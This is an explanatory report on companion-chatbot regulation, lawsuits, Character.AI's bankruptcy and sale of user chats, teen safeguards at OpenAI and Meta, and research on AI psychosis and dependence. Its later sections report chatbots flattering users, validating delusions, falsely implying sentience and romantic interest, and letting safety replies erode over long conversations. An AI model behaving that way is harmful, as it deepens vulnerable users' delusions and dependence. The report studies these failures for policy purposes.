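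Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. If British Columbia's case goes ahead in a Canadian court under Canadian law, OpenAI couldn't rely on the First Amendment or Section 230, so the case could show how a court judges the company's conduct without those defenses.

### Private suits and the January settlement

Families have brought their own cases, mostly for wrongful death, negligence and defective design. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says the suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The parties didn't disclose the terms, including any payments or promised changes.

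Having Google as a defendant probably made a settlement easier to reach. In 2024 it hired Shazeer and De Freitas and licensed Character.AI's technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The families could therefore sue one of the world's richest companies as well as a startup that was losing money. People injured by an independent companion app usually won't have a wealthy second defendant to sue.

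OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, seven of them filed on one day in November 2025. The families of Setzer and Raine could not rely on SB 243, because both boys died before it took effect. For later deaths, the statute's minimum damages of $1,000 add little to a case that could be worth millions. SB 243 may matter more as evidence of negligence. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A family would then not have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have had a crisis protocol.

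Causation is still harder to prove. The family has to show that the missing protocol contributed to the death, just as the Raines must show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's. A conversation log can show what the chatbot wrote, which is more evidence than plaintiffs have in most suicide cases, but it can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

### The federal inquiry

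On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do with information from conversations.

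The FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b), which lets it study industries, so the orders didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

The FTC could still use the answers sooner, to open a case. They should include internal safety tests that SB 243 doesn't require operators to publish. For a first unfair or deceptive practice, the agency usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. But violations of the federal children's privacy law, which covers children under 13, can bring fines of more than $50,000 each from the start, so a companion app's operator could face a larger federal fine for collecting a 12-year-old's email address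 than for manipulating a 15-year-old.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. Character Technologies' chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

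The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but they probably weren't decisive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's court declaration. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after switching to cheaper models and adding advertisements. The company acknowledged in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

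Two buyers won the auction that followed. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement, describes the results:

| Buyer | What it would get | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC | The app, brand, AI models and adult users' accounts | Over $32 million in cash and other consideration |
| Disney | A non-exclusive license to some of the technology and other intellectual property, and certain legal claims | $20 million |

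The first bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales need approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

These sums limit what anyone can win by suing the company. Character.AI has about 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. Kentucky has a little over 1.3% of the US population, so if the accounts are spread evenly, about 28,000 belong to minors there. A penalty of $2,000 for each would come to $56 million, slightly more than the two winning bids combined. If a court instead counted the whole marketing campaign as one violation, the penalty would be $2,000. The company has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and Kentucky would have to share whatever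 is left with the other creditors, including any injured users.

The buyer also wants protection from old claims. According to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, before the auction, required a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. Such terms are common in bankruptcy because few people would buy a failing business along with its lawsuits. They also raise the price, which helps creditors. But the app continues while the people it allegedly harmed can claim only against what is left of the old company.

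### The fight over users' chats

On 23 November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' private chats, which then covered more than 21 million US accounts. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the chats include sexual conversations and talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with supposed therapists and physicians. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

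The states objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the data. They also objected that the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was anonymous. It was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The judge later let its bid open the auction on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Harrison Dupré reports. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the states also objected to Disney's license.

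The states asked the court to reject the proposed terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Their filing refers to the newer statutes in one line, where they argue that the platform can't change owners without the safeguards that "state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require", as quoted by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The filing is part of a bankruptcy dispute and doesn't seek to penalize anyone for breaking a companion law.

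Federal bankruptcy law gives the states some support. If a company promised customers in its privacy policy that it would not transfer their personal information, a court can normally approve a sale that breaks the promise only after appointing a privacy ombudsman and considering whether the sale would violate other laws. Character.AI stated in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company could respond that it is selling a whole business, including its data, which many users would not consider a sale of their information.

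Character.AI partly met the states' requests on 2 December, when it announced that it would not transfer accounts registered to under-18s, or the data associated with them, to Smirks and Pangs. Chats written by children may still transfer if the child registered with a false adult birth date or has since turned 18. In the second case, the states had specifically asked for protection for chats that users created as minors.

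The company argues that transferring adults' accounts isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the accounts will move with the platform so users can keep their characters and chat histories. Users who are attached to their characters may well want that, and deleting every chat would repeat what happened to Alibaba's users in China. A reasonable compromise would be to ask each adult at the next login whether to transfer the account or delete it. The November contract instead required an order approving the transfer without anyone's further consent. The parties signed that contract before the auction, so the final terms may differ.

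A sale could also weaken the product's safeguards. Several states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's 2024 suit and found potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The company then voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the states warned in October that a buyer could reverse the restrictions (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). A settlement or court order against the old company would not necessarily bind the new one either.

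Companion laws are more useful here because they apply to whoever operates the chatbot. California's crisis protocol requirement and New York's notice requirement will bind Smirks and Pangs as soon as it takes over, regardless of the sale contract. Character.AI expects the sale to close around 31 December. The companion laws of Washington, Oregon and Colorado take effect on 1 January, as does New York's ban on unsafe features for minors.

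## How companies have responded

Companies made most of their large safety changes after a lawsuit and before any law required them. Makers of therapy apps, by contrast, responded to the statutes, in one case within days. As of December 2026, California's requirement that companies publish crisis protocols and the bans on AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada are in force, but most of the requirements covering the safety features described here start in 2027.

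| Response | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, a therapy app, blocks new users in Illinois | August 2025 | Illinois had just banned AI therapy |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents had sued a month earlier |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Several families had sued; California had enacted SB 243, but it was not yet in force |
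| OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | January 2026 | SB 243 was in force but did not require age checks |
| Meta announces a pause on AI characters for teenagers | January 2026 | Regulators were investigating, and a New Mexico lawsuit was about to go to trial |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Families and Florida had sued; California had not yet enacted Adam's Law |

LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reports that OpenAI faced the Raines' suit, two pending California bills and a letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware expressing "serious concerns" in the weeks before it released its parental controls. The order of events therefore doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes.

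### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company said it was acting on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Before the deadline, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and then reduced that limit. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company planned to offer minors videos, stories and streams with the characters instead.

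The ban depends on an age check. The company's own model uses login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies. Some users must also show identification to Persona, an age verification company, which deletes it after a week, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the age checks raised questions from the start.

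The closest independent test covered an earlier, narrower restriction. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could no longer reach characters based on real people or on franchises such as *Twilight*, while an account registered to an adult could reach all of them. The block therefore worked on children who had given their real age. The new age model was supposed to catch the others, but the test does not show whether it does.

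Character.AI withdrew the feature more gently than New York's 2026 law will require. The company gave some of its heaviest teenage users several extra weeks of hour-long chats to "help minimize disruption", according to Sherwood News. This gave the most attached users longer to adjust, but it also let those most at risk of dependence keep using the product longest.

### How ChatGPT handles teenagers

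OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, block use during set hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time.

Age prediction applies whether or not a parent is involved. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If it estimates that a user may be under 18, it switches the account to the teenage version and invites the user to prove they are an adult by sending a live selfie or identity document to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the image. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions can be wrong.

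In September 2025, OpenAI described its plans for minors and said it might involve the police in "rare cases of acute distress." A month earlier, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, so its policy for teenagers may differ from its policy for adults.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, combines these measures and adds study tools, break reminders and parental alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the aim as supporting learning and "real-world relationships". Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Adam's Law contains similar prohibitions, which take effect in July 2027.

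### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The most thorough independent test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm. Most of its failures were in getting help to teenagers in trouble.

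**Parental alerts.** Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks, triggered four alerts in total, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

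OpenAI disputes this. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute then found that some accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours and others for longer. Linking delays may therefore explain some of the missing alerts, but probably not all. The institute's own explanation is also a guess, based on two accounts that produced alerts.

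**Crisis referrals.** Three child psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a referral, and testers sent those 201 prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
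| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On suicide and self-harm alone, the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested always made a referral, but the institute also included messages that only hinted at danger. Such messages are harder to detect and probably closer to how teenagers write.

The share of replies to these prompts that included a question also fell, from nearly all before the launch to only 13% afterwards. The earlier replies often asked whether the user was safe at that moment. Losing these questions may matter more than the missing hotline numbers, since a teenager who ignores a number might still answer a question. In one test conversation about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT asked only which of two replies the user preferred.

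OpenAI says its own, larger dataset shows that users under 18 saw hotline information more often during the period. Both findings could be true, because total displays can rise if more teenagers raise the subject or if ChatGPT gives more unnecessary referrals. The institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the institute's two rounds of testing, so the teenage mode may not have caused the decline.

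**Age prediction.** Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days discussing middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT wrote that the user was 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to prove that the system fails.

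OpenAI has a reason to wait for several signals of a user's age, because one remark could be a joke or part of a story. But OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) to "default to a safer experience" when unsure of someone's age. Keeping a user who has repeatedly said she is 13 in the adult version for two weeks is hard to reconcile with that promise. Colorado's August draft rules would count a failure to act on such remarks against an operator.

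**Break reminders.** Across nearly 2,000 prompts on the teenage version, testers saw two break reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the feature seems to measure the length of a chat instead of time spent in the app. The test accounts were in California, so SB 243 may have required OpenAI to show these users a three-hour reminder, depending on whether starting a new chat restarts the three hours.

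OpenAI will probably have to change the teenage version of ChatGPT again in 2027. The institute's test accounts had memory on by default, and Adam's Law will generally prohibit that for children from July. ChatGPT also told a tester that its favorite color was "probably deep blue", a harmless answer that New York's ban on giving minors personal opinions appears to cover from January.

The Youth AI Safety Institute isn't a disinterested judge, because Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws. But the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) also discloses funding from makers of some of the products the institute tests, which would give it a reason to be lenient. The institute published its methods and OpenAI's correction about linking, so readers can judge the evidence. The Family Online Safety Institute's earlier evaluation, in November 2025, also found delayed enforcement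 and weak age checks in OpenAI's first parental controls, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

### Meta's pause

Meta said on 23 January 2026 that it would block teenagers worldwide from using AI characters in all its apps until it had built a new version with parental controls (Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026)). The pause covers users who gave a teenager's birthday and those Meta's age prediction system identifies as likely minors. Meta had faced criticism over characters that flirted with minors (Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*). It announced the pause shortly before the trial in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit, where its lawyers were trying to exclude testimony about chatbots (Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*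 (2026)).

Removing a feature is easier to verify than making it safer, since anyone with a teenager's account can check whether the characters are gone. But teenagers kept access to Meta's standard assistant, according to Digital Pakistan, and general-purpose chatbots can take on a companion's role without a persona. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including some that involve chatbots, and Meta can't reverse those changes on its own.

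### Therapy apps that left or changed their description

Within days of Illinois's ban, Ash, an app advertised as the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped people in the state from setting up a profile and told them that Illinois was still working out its policy on such services (Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025)). In a later message, Ash urged them to email their legislators, arguing that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving alone the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control (Fortune (2025)).

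Ash's maker has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is largely right about general-purpose chatbots. People in Illinois can no longer use Ash, which was built for therapy, but they can still use ChatGPT. How much they lost depends on how well Ash works, and the Therabot trial can't show that because it tested a different chatbot.

Earkick, another mental health app, used to describe its chatbot on its website as "your empathetic AI counselor" and now calls it a "chatbot for self care", Newsday reports. Its co-founder, Karin Stephan, maintained that "we're not diagnosing". The app has a button for calling someone the user trusts and suggests a therapist if the user's mental health worsens, but Stephan said it was never designed to prevent suicide.

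The new description could satisfy Tennessee's law but may not be enough in Illinois. It is more accurate, since "counselor" makes the app sound more qualified than it is, but someone in serious distress may now find it harder to tell what the app is for.

### Lobbying over the bills

In California, trade groups including TechNet and CCIA opposed an early version of SB 243, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That version included limits on rewards given to users at unpredictable intervals. By September 2025, technology groups preferred SB 243 to AB 1064, the broader bill that Newsom later vetoed. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a "lobbying blitz" over the two bills. SB 243 became law without the rule on rewards or the proposed audits, though lobbying may not have caused every change.

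Google's role in other states is less clear. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's law but limited who could sue and narrowly defined when an operator had duties to minors. All except Georgia's also exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have helped Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

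Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, said such bills would be "cementing the status quo" while legislators believed they had fixed the problem. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accused technology lobbyists of supplying whole bills and using other groups to simulate local support. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

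The bills' similar wording shows that they had a common source, but it doesn't show that Google wrote it, because legislators often copy one another. Five of the six states enacted companion laws, but Hawaii's has no exemption for narrow uses. Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth bill.

Bagchi also objected to Hawaii's test for whether an operator knows a user's age, which critics considered too weak. He said operators can't verify that someone is a minor without invading privacy. That is a fair objection to mandatory age checks, but some companies have since voluntarily introduced age prediction, which already involves analyzing users' behavior.

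The Consumer Technology Association opposed a New York bill against chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, such as therapists. It argued that the bill would stop chatbots from giving basic information and invite frivolous lawsuits (Clark, 2026, *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*). A broadly worded bill could have those effects, but one that only banned chatbots from claiming false credentials would not.

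OpenAI has taken different positions at different levels of government. In August 2025 it was among the companies seeking help from the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A year later it supported Adam's Law. The law exempts OpenAI's smaller rivals from its audits until 2032, so until then OpenAI takes on a burden that most companion apps avoid and gains no advantage over rivals that couldn't afford the audits.

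OpenAI's relationship with Common Sense Media has also shifted. The two began a partnership in January 2024 to produce guides for families and teachers (THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024)). In January 2026 they merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Nine months later, Common Sense Media's institute did not give OpenAI a good rating and called on it to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

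### What companies publish about their safeguards

SB 243 requires operators to publish "details" of their crisis protocols but doesn't specify how much. An operator could comply by stating that it detects suicidal thoughts and shows a hotline number, without giving the detector's error rate. OpenAI publishes more than many companies about its version for teenagers, including its rules for the model and test results for users under 18, and the institute credited it for this. The table compares OpenAI's published material with what an outsider would need to know.

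| Safeguard | What OpenAI has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about self-harm and eating disorders | Results of model tests on difficult cases | Performance in real conversations |
| Parental alerts | The subjects covered and a target of one hour | What triggers an alert, and how often the system misses a crisis |
| Age prediction | The kinds of signal it uses | How many minors it misses and how many adults it flags |

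Torney and Radesky, two Common Sense Media specialists, also asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts. That figure matters because alerts can't reach parents who never linked an account.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details private, since a teenager who knew exactly what triggered an alert could avoid it. Publishing error rates and delivery times carries much less of this risk. After the institute sent OpenAI a draft of the test results, the company updated its help center to say that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Before that update, a parent who linked an account during a crisis could reasonably have believed the alerts were already on.

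## Which harms the laws reach and which they miss

Chatbot laws work best against harms that an outsider can see in one message, such as a sexual reply to a child. They do much less about harms that build up over weeks, especially in adults. As of December 2026, three states require crisis protocols and several more limit AI therapy, but most US rules on manipulation, flattery and dependence take effect in 2027 and protect only minors.

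### Eight harms and the duties that address them

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each harm happens. The evidence that the matching duty prevents it is usually weaker.

| Harm | Main duties | Users protected | In force in December 2026? | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed crisis response | Crisis protocols in all twelve companion laws | All ages | In New York, California and Hawaii | Strong, from tests and chat logs |
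| Sexual content with minors | Content rules in California and New York | Minors | In California, under SB 243 | Moderate, from regulators' findings and lawsuits |
| Manipulation to prolong use | Bans in Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, New York and California | Minors | No, from 2027 | Moderate for the tactics, weaker for their effects |
| Growing dependence | California's default limits on use and memory; China's ban on inducing dependence | Minors in California, all ages in China | In China only | Moderate for attachment, weak for lasting harm |
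| Sycophantic support for delusions | Limits on flattery in New York and California | Minors | No, from 2027 | Strong in tests, weak on whether it causes illness |
| Safeguards weakening over long conversations | Escalation duties in Oregon, Colorado and Georgia; California's audits | All ages for escalation, minors for audits | No, from 2027, with first audits due by 2029 | Strong in simulations, limited in real use |
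| Replacement of human care | Bans on AI therapy and false credentials | All ages | In Illinois, Nevada and other states | Weak, since few studies show what care users would otherwise have had |
| Distress when a companion changes or closes | China's duty to announce closures; no equivalent in the main US laws | All ages in China | In China only | Moderate, from users' accounts and one trial |

### Delusions

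"AI psychosis" is an informal name for psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. It isn't a recognized diagnosis. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), the reported delusions have three main themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and an AI that returns the user's love. According to the paper, nobody has established that chatbots cause the illness.

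Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of them were in their first psychotic episode. The chatbot had mostly amplified symptoms, and it seemed to set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

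The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose chatbot use a clinician had written down. Bergson and colleagues consider their rate consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure, unlike theirs, includes people whose symptoms may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

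*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. One of the 19 died by suicide. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages.

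The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether ordinary users see less flattery. Its definition of sycophancy is also broad, since it includes summarizing what the user has said, which good therapists do too. Romance could lengthen conversations, but people who plan to talk for a long time may also be more likely to turn romantic.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how flattery could mislead even someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. As a simplified illustration, suppose a user gives an odd theory a one-in-ten chance of being true and thinks the chatbot judges such theories correctly 60% of the time. If the user treats each agreement as a separate opinion, the odds rise by half every time the chatbot agrees, and after ten agreements the user is more than 85% confident.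 But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its agreement is not evidence that the theory is true.

This shows that people who aren't foolish can spiral, though it doesn't show how often that happens. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that chatbots' sycophancy and false statements combine with a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use. That fits the Vanderbilt records, where most cases involved worsening symptoms.

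New York's ban on sycophancy and California's limit on excessive praise protect only minors, so they would help few of these people. The Vanderbilt patients had a median age of 27.5, and the four people who gave Moore and colleagues their ages were between 30 and 55.

### Dependence in adults

The most informative experiment on dependence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025). In the trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned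 each person to one of five versions, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions.

At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment grew, however, and users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month even as they felt less understood.

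Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern researchers also see in addiction. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. When the conversations were also personal, they estimated one more for every 11.

This pattern doesn't establish that participants were addicted. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and feeling sad about that isn't necessarily unhealthy. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, so people who seek out a companion might respond differently.

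Two of the results raise doubts about the new laws. First, participants became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, while the warmest version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level, so rules aimed at openly romantic chatbots could miss the ones people get most attached to. Second, memory, which both New York and California restrict for minors, had little effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. The trial doesn't prove the restrictions wrong, since a month of short chats with adults is very different from a teenager's year of nightly conversations, but it weakens the case for treating memory as a main cause of dependence.

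China bans inducing dependence, but nobody has a measurable standard for it. The trial may also help with this problem. An operator could regularly ask a sample of users how much they enjoy the chatbot and how much they would miss it, then check whether the answers diverge. This would be cheap and more informative than average session length.

### Whether the laws wrongly treat adults as safe

Most US rules about relationships with chatbots protect only users under 18, yet the best evidence of delusions and dependence comes from adults. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of them had used general-purpose chatbots. According to the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), psychologists are pressing for safeguards for "vulnerable users", a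 different group from minors.

Defenders of the laws can point out that adults get some protection. Crisis protocols and therapy bans apply at any age, and from January 2027 New York's feature bans will cover adults who don't pass an age check. More importantly, adults are entitled to relationships that other people think are bad for them. A 40-year-old who prefers an AI girlfriend to dating may be content, and the state would need strong evidence to limit how long he talks to it.

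That reply is convincing against time limits or a ban on romance for adults. It is much less convincing against rules on deception, because people can't freely choose a relationship if the chatbot has falsely told them that it loves them and fears being deleted. In the trial, warm chatbots also made people slightly more likely to believe that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

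Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not misrepresent their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. The rule on sentience is easier to defend because users who know what a chatbot is would lose little. California will bar chatbots from claiming to be sentient to children starting in July 2027, and extending the ban to adults would be a modest change.

Any rule that stops chatbots from telling adults they are alive would need an exception for fiction, because a novelist may need a robot character that says it is alive. But one person in the chat log study began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. An operator could allow the fiction and still have the chatbot answer honestly when a user pauses the story to ask whether it is alive.

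### What changes over a long conversation

A second complaint is that the laws regulate single messages when the harm accumulates over many. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how risk develops in 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. A language model played 30 users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and another model scored the chatbot's replies for risk.

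The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and worsened fastest when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Many of the worst replies did something usually supportive, such as validating a feeling, but reinforced that user's problem. Simulated users without a mental health problem received significantly safer replies. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

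Language models served as both the user and the judge, and the simulated users were designed to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often real conversations go wrong. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with those of 27 clinicians, though the clinicians' ratings agreed even less with one another. Companies have since replaced several of the chatbots. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, whose chatbot was not in the test.

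Persistent pressure may matter as much as the length of a conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older chatbots with 50 simulated patients. The chatbots first crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.2 turns when the patient followed a planned path, but after only 4.6 when the patient adapted to their replies and pushed on any weakness. The most common failure was promising the patient that things would definitely be fine, which a filter looking for dangerous words would probably miss.

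In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models over a longer period. They sent each model the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who was isolated and short of sleep and gradually became psychotic. Four models never treated the messages as a sign of a mental health problem. The table shows how widely the models varied.

| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days it advised limiting or stopping chatbot use |
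|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

The researchers criticize the models at both extremes, Claude Haiku 4.5 for responding prematurely and GPT-5.1 Instant for continuing to present itself as the user's helper even though it recognized the problem. They tested each model only once, with messages that didn't adapt to its replies, so another run might have gone differently. They ran the tests in November and December 2025, so the results don't cover newer models.

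*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) analyzed about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers labeled what each user expressed and how the chatbot replied. They then estimated how likely each kind of reply was using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain a system's behavior. When users were distressed, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika tended to ask questions, and Character.AI had no dominant approach, perhaps because the data mixed many characters.

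Only the GPT-4.1 data, from 110 people, covered four weeks. When these users expressed inner distress, the estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chatbot set more limits and made more referrals instead, but it rarely challenged users' beliefs. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a gradual withdrawal. A more benign explanation is that the chatbot had information from earlier sessions, which may have made some questions unnecessary. The study didn't measure whether anyone's health got worse.

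A count of referrals, like the one California requires after talk of suicide, could make a change like this look like progress. The escalation duties in Oregon and Colorado will do better from January 2027, but they depend on the user expressing suicidal thoughts or another crisis, so a slowly growing delusion may never trigger them.

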